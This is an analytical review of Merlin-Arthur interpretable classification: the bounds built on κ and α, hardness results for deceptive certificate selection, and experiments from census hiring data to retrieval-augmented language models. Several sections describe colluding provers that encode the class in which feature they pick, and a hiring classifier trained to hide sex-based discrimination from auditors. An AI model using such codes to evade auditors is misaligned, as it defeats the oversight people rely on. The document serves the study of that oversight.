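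If Merlin may show any subset of the pixels, K is about 2 to the power of the number of pixels, and κ can grow that fast. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset in which one class contains every image with exactly m red pixels and the other contains an image that is entirely red. The features are sets of m red pixels. Each image in the first class contains exactly one such set, while the red image contains all of them, just as one picture contained all the fish. With 16 pixels and m = 8, κ is 12,870. With 784 pixels and m = 392, it is about 10²³⁴.

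No collection could hold that many images, and within a finite collection of equally weighted images κ can't exceed the number in the larger class. But the relevant κ is that of the distribution the images come from, and this limit doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, a limit in the thousands or millions would make the guarantees almost uninformative.

Concepts could help keep the number of features small. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first converts an image into a list of concepts, from which Merlin selects. The paper states that κ is at most the number of active concepts in any input. This follows from the proof above if Merlin shows one concept at a time, but the paper's Merlin can show several, and then each combination is a feature. For example, suppose one class has six images, each with a different pair out of four concepts, and the other has one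 image with all four. If Merlin shows pairs, κ is at least 6, although no image has more than four active concepts. With 30 active concepts and a Merlin that shows five, the proof's limit is 142,506 instead of 30.

### Synergy without seeing the combination

The fish-and-fruit data also contain synergy. Each picture can be described by twelve yes-or-no variables, one for each item. The trout is present in one of seven pictures in each class, so knowing whether it is present gives 0 bits about the class. All twelve variables together determine the class, which is 1 bit, and all of it is synergy by Griffith and Koch's definition.

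This synergy is easier to find than that of parity. Knowing whether each of two fish is present gives 0.22 bits about the class, because a picture with both must be the crowded one. Checking a fish and a fruit gives no information about the class. With the parity of ten bits, checking fewer than ten of them reveals nothing about it.

Arthur, however, never sees the combination, because Merlin shows him one fish and he doesn't learn whether there are others. He is wrong about one picture in seven, whereas someone with all twelve variables would never make a mistake. Arthur still does well because any one fish establishes that there is at least one, and that fact is informative.

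Synergy alone doesn't make this possible. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten fair bits and the features are the values of single bits. A set F that leaves out at least one position is equally common among odd and even inputs, because parity is independent of any nine bits. A set with one value for each of the ten positions misses one of the 1,024 possible inputs, so it covers all 512 inputs of one class and 511 of the other, and κ = 512/511, or about 1.002. The converse does hold. If the classes are balanced, every feature in a set has a precision of 0.5, and the set has a ratio above 1, then the features are synergistic, because the presence of at least one of them is informative even though no single feature is.

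### A code that is hard to copy

The fish rule also fits Puli and colleagues' definition of an encoding explanation. The trout occurs in one picture of each class. Merlin always shows it when it is alone, but if Merlin picks at random from the crowded picture, he shows the trout only one time in six. When Merlin shows the trout, the probability of the first class is 6/7, compared with 1/2 among all pictures that contain it. An overseer who knows how Merlin chooses therefore gets 0.41 bits of information about the class from being shown the trout, even though the trout's presence in a picture provides none.

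Other codes depend on a free choice, such as which pixel to show in Jethani and colleagues' one-pixel experiment. In the fish-and-fruit data, Merlin has no choice in 12 of the 14 pictures, because each has only one item to show. He has a choice in the two crowded pictures, but it doesn't affect Arthur's answer. Arthur is misled because he can't tell a lone trout from a trout with five other fish around it.

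Morgana has to pick from the same pictures, and this lack of choice protects the code. This table compares three cases in which a single feature carries 0 bits. In the parity case, Merlin's code is to show a 1 if the parity is odd and a 0 if it is even.

| Case | Information in all presence variables (bits) | κ | How often Morgana can fool Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea for boats, sky for islands | 0 | 1 | Always |
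| Parity of ten bits | 1 | 1.002 | Almost always |
| Fish and fruit | 1 | 6 | 1 time in 7 |

Testing an explainer against an adversary therefore exposes the first two codes immediately. It exposes the third only if the test includes a crowded picture, and even then the failure looks like an ordinary error on an unusual input.

### How likely this is in real data

Wäldchen and colleagues think that a large AFC will rarely cause trouble in practice, for two reasons. First, Merlin and Arthur have to learn their strategy from training data, while completeness and soundness are measured on separate test data, so an intricate set of pixels that happens to have a high κ among the training images will probably not work on new ones. Second, finding such a set should be computationally hard, even where one exists.

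The argument from learning is convincing for the red pixels, because the set has no simple description and Merlin and Arthur would have to memorise it. It is much weaker for the fish, because "any fish" is a simple rule that an image classifier could easily learn and that would also work on new pictures of the same kind. Lists, catalogues and warnings that quote many examples at once have the same structure as the crowded picture, so the problem seems more likely to arise in text than in photographs.

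None of this replaces measuring κ. *Interactive Classification 3* predicts that κ in real datasets is far below the exponential worst case, but calls the analysis of these barriers "highly speculative" and says nobody has verified it on real data. Wäldchen and colleagues write that they can't currently confirm whether a dataset has a small AFC. Computing κ exactly means searching over all sets of features, and even a single ratio requires knowing how often a feature recurs, which the Merlin-Arthur approach was meant to avoid. Turan and colleagues ran experiments on datasets including ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but did not estimate κ, which they say can't in general be estimated from data.

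## What an adversarial prover can guarantee

An overseer can measure completeness and soundness with only a test set and two provers. Wäldchen and colleagues designed the Merlin-Arthur game so that the overseer can use these two measurements to judge features whose precision cannot be checked directly.

### The rules of the game

In each round, Merlin and Morgana receive the same input and may know its class. Each picks a feature that the input contains. Arthur then receives one of the two features, without the rest of the input or the sender's name, and answers.

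Arthur must give the same answer to the same feature, whoever sent it. If he knew the sender, he could agree with Merlin that sea means boat and sky means island, and answer "don't know" to everything from Morgana. He would never make a mistake, and the features would still carry 0 bits.

"Don't know" counts as a failure if the feature came from Merlin, but not if it came from Morgana. If Arthur couldn't give this answer, Morgana could always show him a patch of empty sky. He would have to name a class, and he would be wrong about every picture of the other class. If Arthur always answered "don't know", Morgana could never fool him, but he would fail every time with Merlin.

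Suppose every boat picture contains a hull, every island picture contains a palm tree, and neither occurs in the other class. Morgana then makes the sea-and-sky code useless in stages:

| Stage | Merlin shows | Arthur's answer to sea and sky | Right with Merlin | Not fooled by Morgana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin and Arthur use the code | Sea or sky | "Boat" and "island" | 100% | 0% |
| Arthur abandons the code | Sea or sky | "Don't know" | 0% | 100% |
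| Merlin changes his features | Hull or palm tree | "Don't know" | 100% | 100% |

Training may never reach the last stage, so Wäldchen and colleagues train first and then test on new data, as people do with ordinary classifiers. Computing precise features directly isn't a realistic alternative, because for neural networks with two or more layers, even roughly approximating the smallest one is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

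The test measures two error rates. The completeness error εc is how often Arthur fails to identify the right class from Merlin's features, and the soundness error εs is how often Morgana leads him to the wrong class. Each is reported for the class where it is highest, because otherwise an Arthur who always answered "boat" could score well on a dataset made up mostly of boats.

### Removing the inputs where Arthur fails

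An input counts as a failure if Merlin can't get the right answer from Arthur or Morgana can get the wrong one. For a given Merlin, ε_M is the share of inputs that are failures when Arthur plays as well as possible against a Morgana who fools him whenever she can. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a min-max theorem showing that Merlin's features have a precision of 1 on some subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε_M of the data.

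The proof applies to the pictures that remain after all the failures are removed. Suppose Merlin shows Arthur a hull from one of the remaining boat pictures, and a remaining island picture contains the same hull. Arthur must answer "boat" to this hull, because otherwise the boat picture would be a failure. But then Morgana could show him the hull from the island picture and get the wrong answer, so the island picture would be a failure and would already have been removed. Every remaining picture with this hull therefore shows a boat.

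The theorem holds for any Merlin and without any assumption about κ, but it requires a perfect Morgana, which usually means trying every feature of every input. This is feasible for small tables. In a census dataset with 14 entries per person, there are 3,432 ways to show seven entries and 9,907 ways to show between one and seven.

In the fish-and-fruit data, the failures are the two crowded pictures, so ε_M is 1/7. Each fish and each fruit occurs in only one class among the other 12 pictures, but has a precision of 0.5 among all 14. *Interactive Classification 3* uses this case to show that one can't simply conclude that the precision on the full data is at least 1 − ε_M.

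Removing so few inputs can raise precision this much because the failures are the inputs that make Merlin's features ambiguous, rather than a random sample. One such input can make many features ambiguous at once. With 999 fish and 999 fruits, removing 0.1% of the pictures raises the precision of every feature from 0.5 to 1.

An overseer can't set the failures aside when a new picture arrives, because recognising a failure requires knowing the picture's true class.

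### A bound for all the data

For a guarantee that covers every input, Wäldchen and colleagues need three more numbers. One is κ. Another is α, Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's. The last is the class imbalance B, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. They prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB))

For boats and islands in equal numbers (B = 1), the proof runs as follows:

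1. Merlin fails for at most εc of the boats. His features for those boats may be worthless, so the proof subtracts εc in full.
2. Let F be the set of features with which Merlin succeeds on boats. At least 1 − εc of the boats contain one of them. Any island that contains one gives Morgana a way to fool Arthur. If she always finds it, at most εs of the islands contain a feature from F. If she is less successful, the share of islands divided by the share of boats is still at most εs/(α(1 − εc)).
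3. A single feature may be weaker evidence than the whole set. By the definition of κ, the ratio of islands to boats for Merlin's features is on average at most κ times the ratio for F.
4. If there are t islands for every boat, islands make up t/(1 + t) of the total. This function is concave, so Jensen's inequality applies, as it did for the bound on information. Inserting the ratio from step 3 gives the fraction in the formula.

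The same argument works for islands, and averaging over the two classes completes the proof.

The dataset with n fish and n fruits shows that a better proof couldn't remove the bound's dependence on κ. Both errors are 1/(n + 1), κ is n, and B is 1. Both provers always find a convincing feature if the picture contains one, so α is also 1. Then 1 − εc and κεs both equal n/(n + 1), so the fraction is 1/2 and the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1). The true precision is 1/2. The bound is 0.36 for n = 6 and 0.49 for n = 99, and it approaches the true precision as n grows.

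Suppose a test finds that both errors are 0.1, with α = B = 1. If κ is 1, the fraction is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. The precision is then at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, which guarantees 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 bits. If κ is 6, the overseer sees the same test results, but the fraction is 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4. The guaranteed precision is then 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, so no information is guaranteed.

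| κ | Precision, errors of 0.1 | Bits, errors of 0.1 | Precision, errors of 0.01 | Bits, errors of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 50 | Below 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

Smaller errors can make up for a larger κ, but the errors required soon become impractically small. For 5 × 5 patches of a 28 × 28 image, the only proven upper bound on κ is 576. If κ were 576 and εc were 1%, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on at most 0.017% of inputs.

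Testing for such a low error takes a lot of data. Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to correct for the limited size of a test set. With 10,000 test inputs per class and 95% confidence, this correction alone adds 1.5 percentage points to each error. Even with statistics better suited to rare events, Morgana would have to fail on about 18,000 inputs in a row to show that the error is this low.

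Class imbalance barely lowers the precision bound but can make it much less informative. With κ = α = 1 and errors of 0.1, the bound falls only from 0.80 to 0.79 when the classes go from equal to a 90:10 split. But with a 90:10 split, always guessing the larger class is right 90% of the time, and the bound on information, h(0.9) − h(0.79), is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

This becomes a serious problem with many classes. Turan and colleagues extend the theory by asking, for each class, whether an input belongs to it. With 1,000 equally common classes, the uncertainty about the answer is only h(0.001) = 0.011 bits. Their bound then doesn't guarantee any information about a class unless the precision for that question exceeds 0.999.

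All these guarantees apply to the distribution the test inputs come from. In one well-known photo collection, water is strong evidence for a boat, though plenty of real water has no boat on it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, when the bound is strong, most of Merlin's features are either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the test data. If Merlin keeps choosing water, that is a reason to check the collection for bias.

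### When Morgana is too weak

The bound depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α, so a Morgana with a sixth of Merlin's success rate weakens the guarantee as much as a κ of 6 does.

α is the smaller of two ratios, one for "boat" and one for "island". The ratio for "boat" is based on all inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of "boat". Some of these inputs are boats and some may be islands. The ratio is the rate at which Morgana gets the answer "boat" on these islands, divided by the rate at which Merlin gets it on these boats. The ratio for "island" is defined in the same way. Morgana can therefore be imperfect, as long as she finds the kind of features that Merlin finds, about as often as he does.

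Suppose Merlin and Arthur use the sea-and-sky code, but Morgana searches so badly that she finds the right patch in only 10% of the pictures. Then εc = 0 and εs = 0.1, which looks like a good result. But the true α is 0.1 and κ is 1, so κεs/α = 1. The guaranteed precision is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which equals the true precision. An overseer who assumed that α was 1 would calculate 0.91 and wrongly conclude that sea is good evidence for a boat.

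Random search can easily be this bad. If only one of an image's 576 patches would fool Arthur, 58 different random tries find it 10% of the time. (Wäldchen and colleagues give a formula for this kind of search, but it has the ratio upside down.)

Giving both provers the same algorithm seems like a fair solution. Wäldchen and colleagues expect α to be large in realistic cases if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, and they suggest giving her more iterations or more starting points. But the same algorithm may face a much harder search in one class than in the other. They construct a dataset to show this:

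- Each sparse image has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s.
- For each sparse image there is a dense image that contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero ones.
- Merlin shows all k pixels of a sparse image, or any k + 1 non-zero pixels of a dense one.
- Arthur answers "sparse" if he sees k pixels that add up to s, "dense" if he sees k + 1 pixels, and "don't know" otherwise.

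Arthur is right every time, yet the k pixels carry no information because they occur once in each class. To fool him, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a dense image that add up to s, which is the NP-hard subset sum problem. Merlin doesn't have to search, because the k pixels are the only non-zero ones in a sparse image. A test with a realistic Morgana could therefore show almost perfect soundness even though every dense image contains a feature that would fool Arthur.

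The example works only if pixel values have many digits. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, dynamic programming solves the problem quickly. The dataset proves that α can be tiny, but it is weak evidence that α is tiny for real images.

The strength of Morgana matters most when the two sides have different interests. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a law that requires hiring software to have high completeness and soundness. An auditor would measure soundness with their own Morgana, using the company's past decisions as the true classes. If soundness were high, the auditor could treat Merlin's features as the real basis of the decisions and inspect them for race, sex and closely related attributes.

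This works only if the auditor's Morgana is about as strong as the company's Merlin. The company has an advantage because it can train Merlin and Arthur together for as long as it likes and knows which features Arthur accepts. An auditor with a small computing budget, or one who can only send Arthur features and read his answers, might report high soundness only because the search was poor.

The auditor usually can't correct for this by measuring α, because that would require knowing which inputs contain a convincing feature that Morgana missed. Turan and colleagues see the same problem with α as with κ, so they use the theory to motivate testing completeness and soundness, and don't claim to have measured the guarantee.

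### The difficulty of finding deceptive features

Even if a dataset has a large κ, Merlin and Arthur still have to find the features that exploit it. Wäldchen studied how hard this is in the 2023 paper on deceptive certificate selection. In it, Merlin and Arthur collude to find the features with the lowest average precision that keep both errors below given limits.

The paper describes a dataset as a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Every input, whether in the class or outside it, is a point, and so is every feature. A link joins each input to each feature it contains. For every input in the class, Merlin chooses one of the linked features. Arthur decides which features to accept as evidence for the class.

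Wäldchen shows that anyone who could always solve this problem could also solve a well-known NP-hard one, the densest k-subgraph problem. It asks for the k points in a graph that have the most links among them. The translation turns any such graph into a dataset:

- Each point becomes an input outside the class.
- Each link becomes two inputs in the class, which share a good feature and a bad feature. The good feature occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The bad feature also occurs in the two outside inputs that stand for the ends of the link, so its precision is 2/4 = 0.5.
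- Merlin must succeed on every input in the class, so Arthur has to accept every feature that Merlin uses. Morgana may succeed on at most k of the outside inputs.

A bad feature lets Morgana succeed on two outside inputs, but several bad features can share these inputs. If each outside input is a point and each bad feature is a link between two points, Merlin can use the most bad features by finding k points with the most links among them. For k = 4, points that are all linked to one another allow six bad features, while points in a chain allow only three.

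Unless P = NP, then, no fast algorithm can always find the most deceptive choice of features, or even one that is nearly as deceptive. Wäldchen measures deception by the average imprecision, which is 1 minus the average precision. If there are m features, no fast algorithm can guarantee an imprecision within a factor of m^(1/8−ε) of the maximum, for any ε > 0.

This result relies on the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which holds that, for certain sizes and densities, no fast algorithm can tell a random graph from one with an unusually dense part hidden in it. The conjecture implies that no fast algorithm for densest k-subgraph can guarantee a factor better than n^(1/4−ε) on graphs with n points. A graph with n points has fewer than n²/2 links, so the translation produces fewer than n² features, and the exponent 1/4 becomes 1/8 when the bound is stated in terms of the number of features.

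Wäldchen also considers colluders who fix the imprecision they want and then try to minimise Morgana's success so that an auditor won't notice. The factor is then m^(1/4−ε), but the proof needs a stronger conjecture about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose links can join more than two points.

The Dense-vs-Random conjecture had not been refuted as of late 2026. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, 2026) uses it to argue that an algorithm for a network design problem is hard to improve. The paper also cites evidence for the conjecture from Sum-of-Squares relaxations, a powerful general method for such problems. For the same sizes and densities, this method fails to rule out dense parts that a random graph almost certainly doesn't contain.

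If the conjecture fails, there is little to fall back on. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026) point out in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* that nobody has proved that approximating densest k-subgraph is NP-hard, even within a factor of 1.001. All known hardness results for the problem need assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One they list is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems.

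That hypothesis was shown to be false in October 2026, five months after their paper. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, and derives a hardness result for densest k-subgraph from an older, weaker hypothesis instead. The refutation doesn't directly affect the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, but it is a reason to be less confident in any unproven hardness assumption, even a long-standing one.

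Even if the conjecture is true, typical datasets may not be safe. Worst-case hardness means only that every fast algorithm fails on some datasets, which may be rare. Wäldchen notes that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning handles it well in practice. The fish-and-fruit code, for example, requires no difficult search.

The factor m^(1/8) is also small. With 999 fish and 999 fruits, m is 1,998 and m^(1/8) is about 2.6. The most deceptive choice has an imprecision of 0.5, so colluders who fell short of it by a factor of 2.6 would still reach 0.19. From the test results, one would estimate an imprecision of about 0.001, almost 200 times lower. This comparison is rough because results of this kind ignore constant factors.

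Wäldchen accepts that the gap can be this large, but argues that an imprecision well below 0.5 may be good enough, because such features are still far from uninformative. However, a worst-case result can't establish that this limit applies to every dataset, so Merlin may still reach 0.5 on an easy one.

According to *Interactive Classification 3*, determining κ is as hard as exploiting it, so an auditor also can't expect to find the most deceptive set of features and check whether Merlin uses it.

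Wäldchen proposes looking for an average-case result next. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture is a natural starting point because it concerns random graphs. But the graph that links real images or texts to their features is unlikely to look random, since a few inputs may contain very many features. Wäldchen therefore also calls for research on how these graphs are structured in real data.

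## Experiments with adversarial provers

An auditor usually can't measure κ or α, so the theory doesn't establish whether an adversary keeps Merlin and Arthur from using codes in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records and handwritten digits. Later experiments used photographs and language models.

### A hiring classifier that hides its bias

In the census experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to accept only men and then tried to hide this. Merlin could show Arthur one of the 11 entries in a person's record, which included sex, education and working hours. Half of the people were men. A penalty β discouraged Merlin from showing the entry for sex, and a weight γ set how much the mistakes Morgana caused counted in Arthur's training.

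| γ | β | What Merlin shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates, but Morgana can fool him |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other entries | Arthur's accuracy falls to 0.45 |

Every record contains both education and working hours, so the second row is another example of the sea-and-sky code. Morgana can break it by showing a man's working hours or a woman's education. In the last two rows, where soundness was at least 90%, a penalty of 3.5 no longer made Merlin hide sex. A penalty of 10 did, but the discrimination was lost too.

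Ordinary explanation methods did much worse. For each of six popular methods that score the relevance of each entry, the researchers trained a network to predict sex while keeping the sex entry's score low. The networks predicted sex correctly about 98% of the time, yet none of the methods strongly highlighted the sex entry.

The drop to 0.45 applies only to a Merlin who shows a single entry. When the researchers removed sex from the records, an ordinary network still predicted it from the other entries with 75% accuracy. A Merlin who could show several entries might discriminate fairly well without showing sex, and Morgana couldn't stop him, because the evidence would be real.

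Something similar happened when the researchers used the larger penalty and put back marital status and relationship, which they had left out because both strongly indicate sex. Merlin then mostly showed relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", and completeness was 71%. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns whether features are informative, not whether using them is fair, so someone still has to decide whether an employer may use such features.

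The guarantee is also very weak in this case. With completeness of 71%, soundness of 90% and κ = α = 1, it ensures a precision of only 0.59, or 0.02 bits, although the word "husband" alone almost determines the answer.

### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, allowed a direct check of the precision bound. Wäldchen and colleagues used two pairs of digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. The provers could show a fixed number of pixels, which the researchers varied. They compared three designs:

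- **Optimisers:** Both provers search each image separately for the best pixels.
- **Networks:** Both provers are U-Nets, image networks that learn from the training images which pixels to show.
- **Hybrid:** Merlin is a U-Net and Morgana is an optimiser.

They also tried a separate network for each digit, hoping for more stable training, but it turned out to be much less stable.

The researchers estimated a feature's precision by searching the collection for other images with that feature and checking which digit each one showed. One feature that Merlin picked from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one picked from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all 2s. With so few images, the estimate for any one feature is rough, but the average covers many features.

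The researchers calculated the bound assuming that κ and α are close to 1. For large masks, it was close to the measured precision. For small masks, it was far lower, partly because Arthur tended to give up classifying one of the two digits when he saw few pixels, and the bound uses the class where he does worst. The bound was tightest when both provers used the same method. In the hybrid design, it underestimated the precision because Morgana could search the test images directly, while Merlin relied on what he had learned from the training images.

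The measured precision never fell below the bound, which Wäldchen and colleagues take as evidence for their assumption about κ and α. A precision below the bound would have refuted the assumption, but the evidence is weak because precision can also exceed the bound when κ is large and Merlin happens to pick good features.

A test with five digits was more informative about codes. The researchers measured the uncertainty about the digit that remains after learning that the feature is in the image, then subtracted the most uncertainty that Arthur's error rate allows. The difference is the minimum information Arthur must be getting from Merlin's choice. For sea and sky, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when the pixels carried little information. With her, the difference fell to 0 even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors. This is good evidence that an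 adversary can remove codes that depend on a free choice of pixels, at least in small images.

### From pixels to concepts

The pixel version did not work well on photographs. Turan and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on ImageNet. Completeness was 15% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet, while soundness was above 96% on both. High soundness is easy to achieve when Arthur often answers "don't know". The provers could show only about 3% of the pixels in CIFAR-100 and 2% in ImageNet, which made the task harder.

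In the Neural Concept Verifier, published at ICML in 2026, the provers choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, the concept values come from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and each prover shows 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, another network supplies the concepts and the provers show 12.

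Arthur is a nonlinear network because a class can depend on a combination of concepts. In a small demonstration, images belonged to the first class if they contained an orange square or a blue circle. A linear classifier was right 77% of the time, and a small neural network was right 95% of the time.

The table compares completeness with the accuracy of two baselines. ResNet is an ordinary image network that gives no explanation. The concept bottleneck is a nonlinear classifier that predicts from the concepts without provers. COCOLogic consists of photographs classified by logical rules about their contents.

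| Dataset | ResNet | Concept bottleneck | Pixel provers | Concept Verifier | Verifier's soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 79.3% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 69.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 70.1% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The provers don't seem to reduce accuracy much, but it is less clear that they improve it. On photographs, the Verifier chose from the full list of CLIP scores, while the bottleneck received a sparse version of them, so the Verifier's lead on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may come from its richer input.

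The soundness figures depend on the skill of Morgana, a trained network of the same design as Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues had found in experiments with digits that such a network becomes hard to train once Arthur is hard to fool. A soundness of 100% could therefore mean that no misleading set of concepts exists, or that Morgana failed to find one. The choice of concepts certainly has enough capacity to encode the class, since choosing 32 concepts out of 10,000 can convey about 307 bits, and naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10.

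The precision bound doesn't help with ImageNet, whatever κ and α are, because it can never exceed completeness. Completeness was 67%, far below the 99.9% needed with 1,000 classes. Turan and colleagues consider κ and α impossible to estimate in general. They also couldn't estimate precision directly with CLIP scores, because two images almost never have exactly the same values for the chosen concepts.

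Their test of shortcuts avoids this difficulty because it needs only accuracy. In the training data for CLEVR-Hans, irrelevant properties go along with a class. For example, grey cubes indicate one particular class. The test images don't have this pattern. The researchers added different amounts of clean training data, without the shortcut, and measured accuracy on the test images:

| Clean training data | CLEVR-Hans3, bottleneck | CLEVR-Hans3, Verifier | CLEVR-Hans7, bottleneck | CLEVR-Hans7, Verifier |
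|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

Turan and colleagues write that the Verifier had the highest test accuracy in every setting. But without clean data, the bottleneck scored slightly higher on CLEVR-Hans3, by less than the variation between runs. It makes sense that the Verifier needs some clean data, because if grey cubes always go with one class in the training data, they are real evidence there, and Morgana has no counterexample to show. With 1% clean data (105 images), she has some counterexamples.

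### Language models that answer from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents found by a search system, but it may still answer from memory or guess. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2026) puts the language model in Arthur's place. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the retrieved text by blocking the model's attention to it. Merlin tries to keep what supports the right answer, and Morgana tries to provoke a wrong one. Training rewards Arthur for answering correctly from the full text and from Merlin's version. For Morgana's version, it rewards either the correct answer or "Reject".

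The researchers trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B on questions from SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. On Morgana's texts, the trained models gave 25 to 60 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the original models, and 2 to 50 points fewer than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Their accuracy on the full text stayed within three points of that of the models with ordinary fine-tuning.

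Soundness rose most on HotpotQA. This dataset has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning on it gives a model no practice in refusing. Among questions that the models answered correctly from the full text, soundness was 24% to 28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% to 92% after training with the provers. Results on TriviaQA were mixed, and soundness for Qwen3-4B fell from 92% to 85%.

### The explained information fraction

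Deiseroth and colleagues also wanted to know how much of an answer comes from the document. Their explained information fraction (EIF) divides the information that the bound guarantees by the information in the model's answers:

EIF = [1 − h(precision bound)] / [1 − h(accuracy)]

If completeness, soundness and accuracy are all 90%, the precision bound is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.28/0.53 = 0.52. For their main results, they count only questions that the model answers correctly from the full text. The denominator is then 1 bit, and

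conditional EIF = 1 − h(e), where e = εc + εs/(1 − εc + εs)

with both errors measured on those questions. The reported values, as ranges over the three models, are:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with provers |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 0.03 to 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.61 |

Some of these values don't follow from the formula. On TriviaQA, the smaller Llama model had completeness of 99% and soundness of 91% after either kind of training. The formula gives 0.55 both times, but the paper reports 0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.29 for training with the provers.

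A more basic problem is that the fraction can be high for a model that never reads the document. A model that has memorised every answer would answer correctly from both Merlin's text and Morgana's, so both errors would be 0 and the fraction would be 1. An image classifier in Arthur's position sees only the feature, but here Arthur also sees the question, which may be enough for him to answer. Memory mattered in the experiment. Before training with the provers, the probability of the correct answer rose again when Morgana hid almost the entire text, but after training it no longer did.

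*Bounding Hallucinations*, a later article by Parcalabescu about the same project, solves this problem with a stricter definition of soundness. Arthur has to refuse when he gets Morgana's text, so a correct answer from memory counts as a failure. The article covers five question datasets and a 32-billion-parameter model. When the text was insufficient, wrong answers fell by up to 35 percentage points compared with the original models, and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

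The article also describes a test on the case file of a German hydrogen pipeline. Models answered 100 questions about whether the project met a legal condition, and the file didn't settle 22 of them. An internal 30-billion-parameter model recognised 20 of those 22 after training with the provers, and 11 without it. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and was the most accurate over all 100 questions. Each model answered only once, so the test is small, but it suggests that the habit of refusing to answer carries over to documents unlike those in training. The test doesn't measure how informative the evidence was when a model did answer.

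### The missing κ and α

The formula for the fraction leaves out κ and α because Deiseroth and colleagues assume that both are about 1. They argue that very uneven data would be rare and could be filtered out by people, and that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin. But retrieved documents include lists and overviews, which resemble the crowded picture of fish.

The assumption matters most where the errors are largest. For the smaller Llama model on HotpotQA, completeness and soundness were both 90%, and the formula gives a fraction of 0.28. That fraction would fall to 0.14 if κ/α were 2, and to 0 if κ/α were 6. For Qwen3-4B on SQuAD, with completeness of 95% and soundness of 98%, the fraction would stay above 0 until κ/α reached about 39.

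The meaning of κ is also less clear than it is with digits. The theorem compares how often a feature occurs in two classes of inputs. Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and all other answers as the other, but this divides the answers rather than the documents.

Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana makes the result only more pessimistic. But the theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes it more optimistic, because she raises the measured soundness and with it the fraction. A weak Merlin makes the result pessimistic, because he lowers completeness.

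### Hiding one sentence at a time

Morgana's strength depends on how she chooses what to hide. Trying every selection is impractical, so the provers hide one sentence (or word) at a time and record how Arthur's answer probabilities change. Merlin then hides the sentences whose individual removal leaves the correct answer most likely, while Morgana hides those whose individual removal makes a wrong answer most likely.

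This method finds evidence in which every part is necessary, like the two switches of the XOR lamp, because hiding either one makes the answer unknowable. It can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a contract states a deadline in two of its ten sentences. Hiding either one changes nothing, since Arthur can read the other, so both look unimportant. If Morgana hides six sentences and can't tell these two from the rest, she hides both only a third of the time. Otherwise Arthur still sees the deadline and answers correctly, which counts as soundness under the January definition. A Morgana who tried every selection of six sentences would hide both every time.

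Merlin can make the same mistake and hide both sentences, but this lowers completeness and so makes the result more cautious, whereas Morgana's mistakes make it too optimistic. Scoring groups of sentences, as interaction indices do, would address the problem but require more computation.

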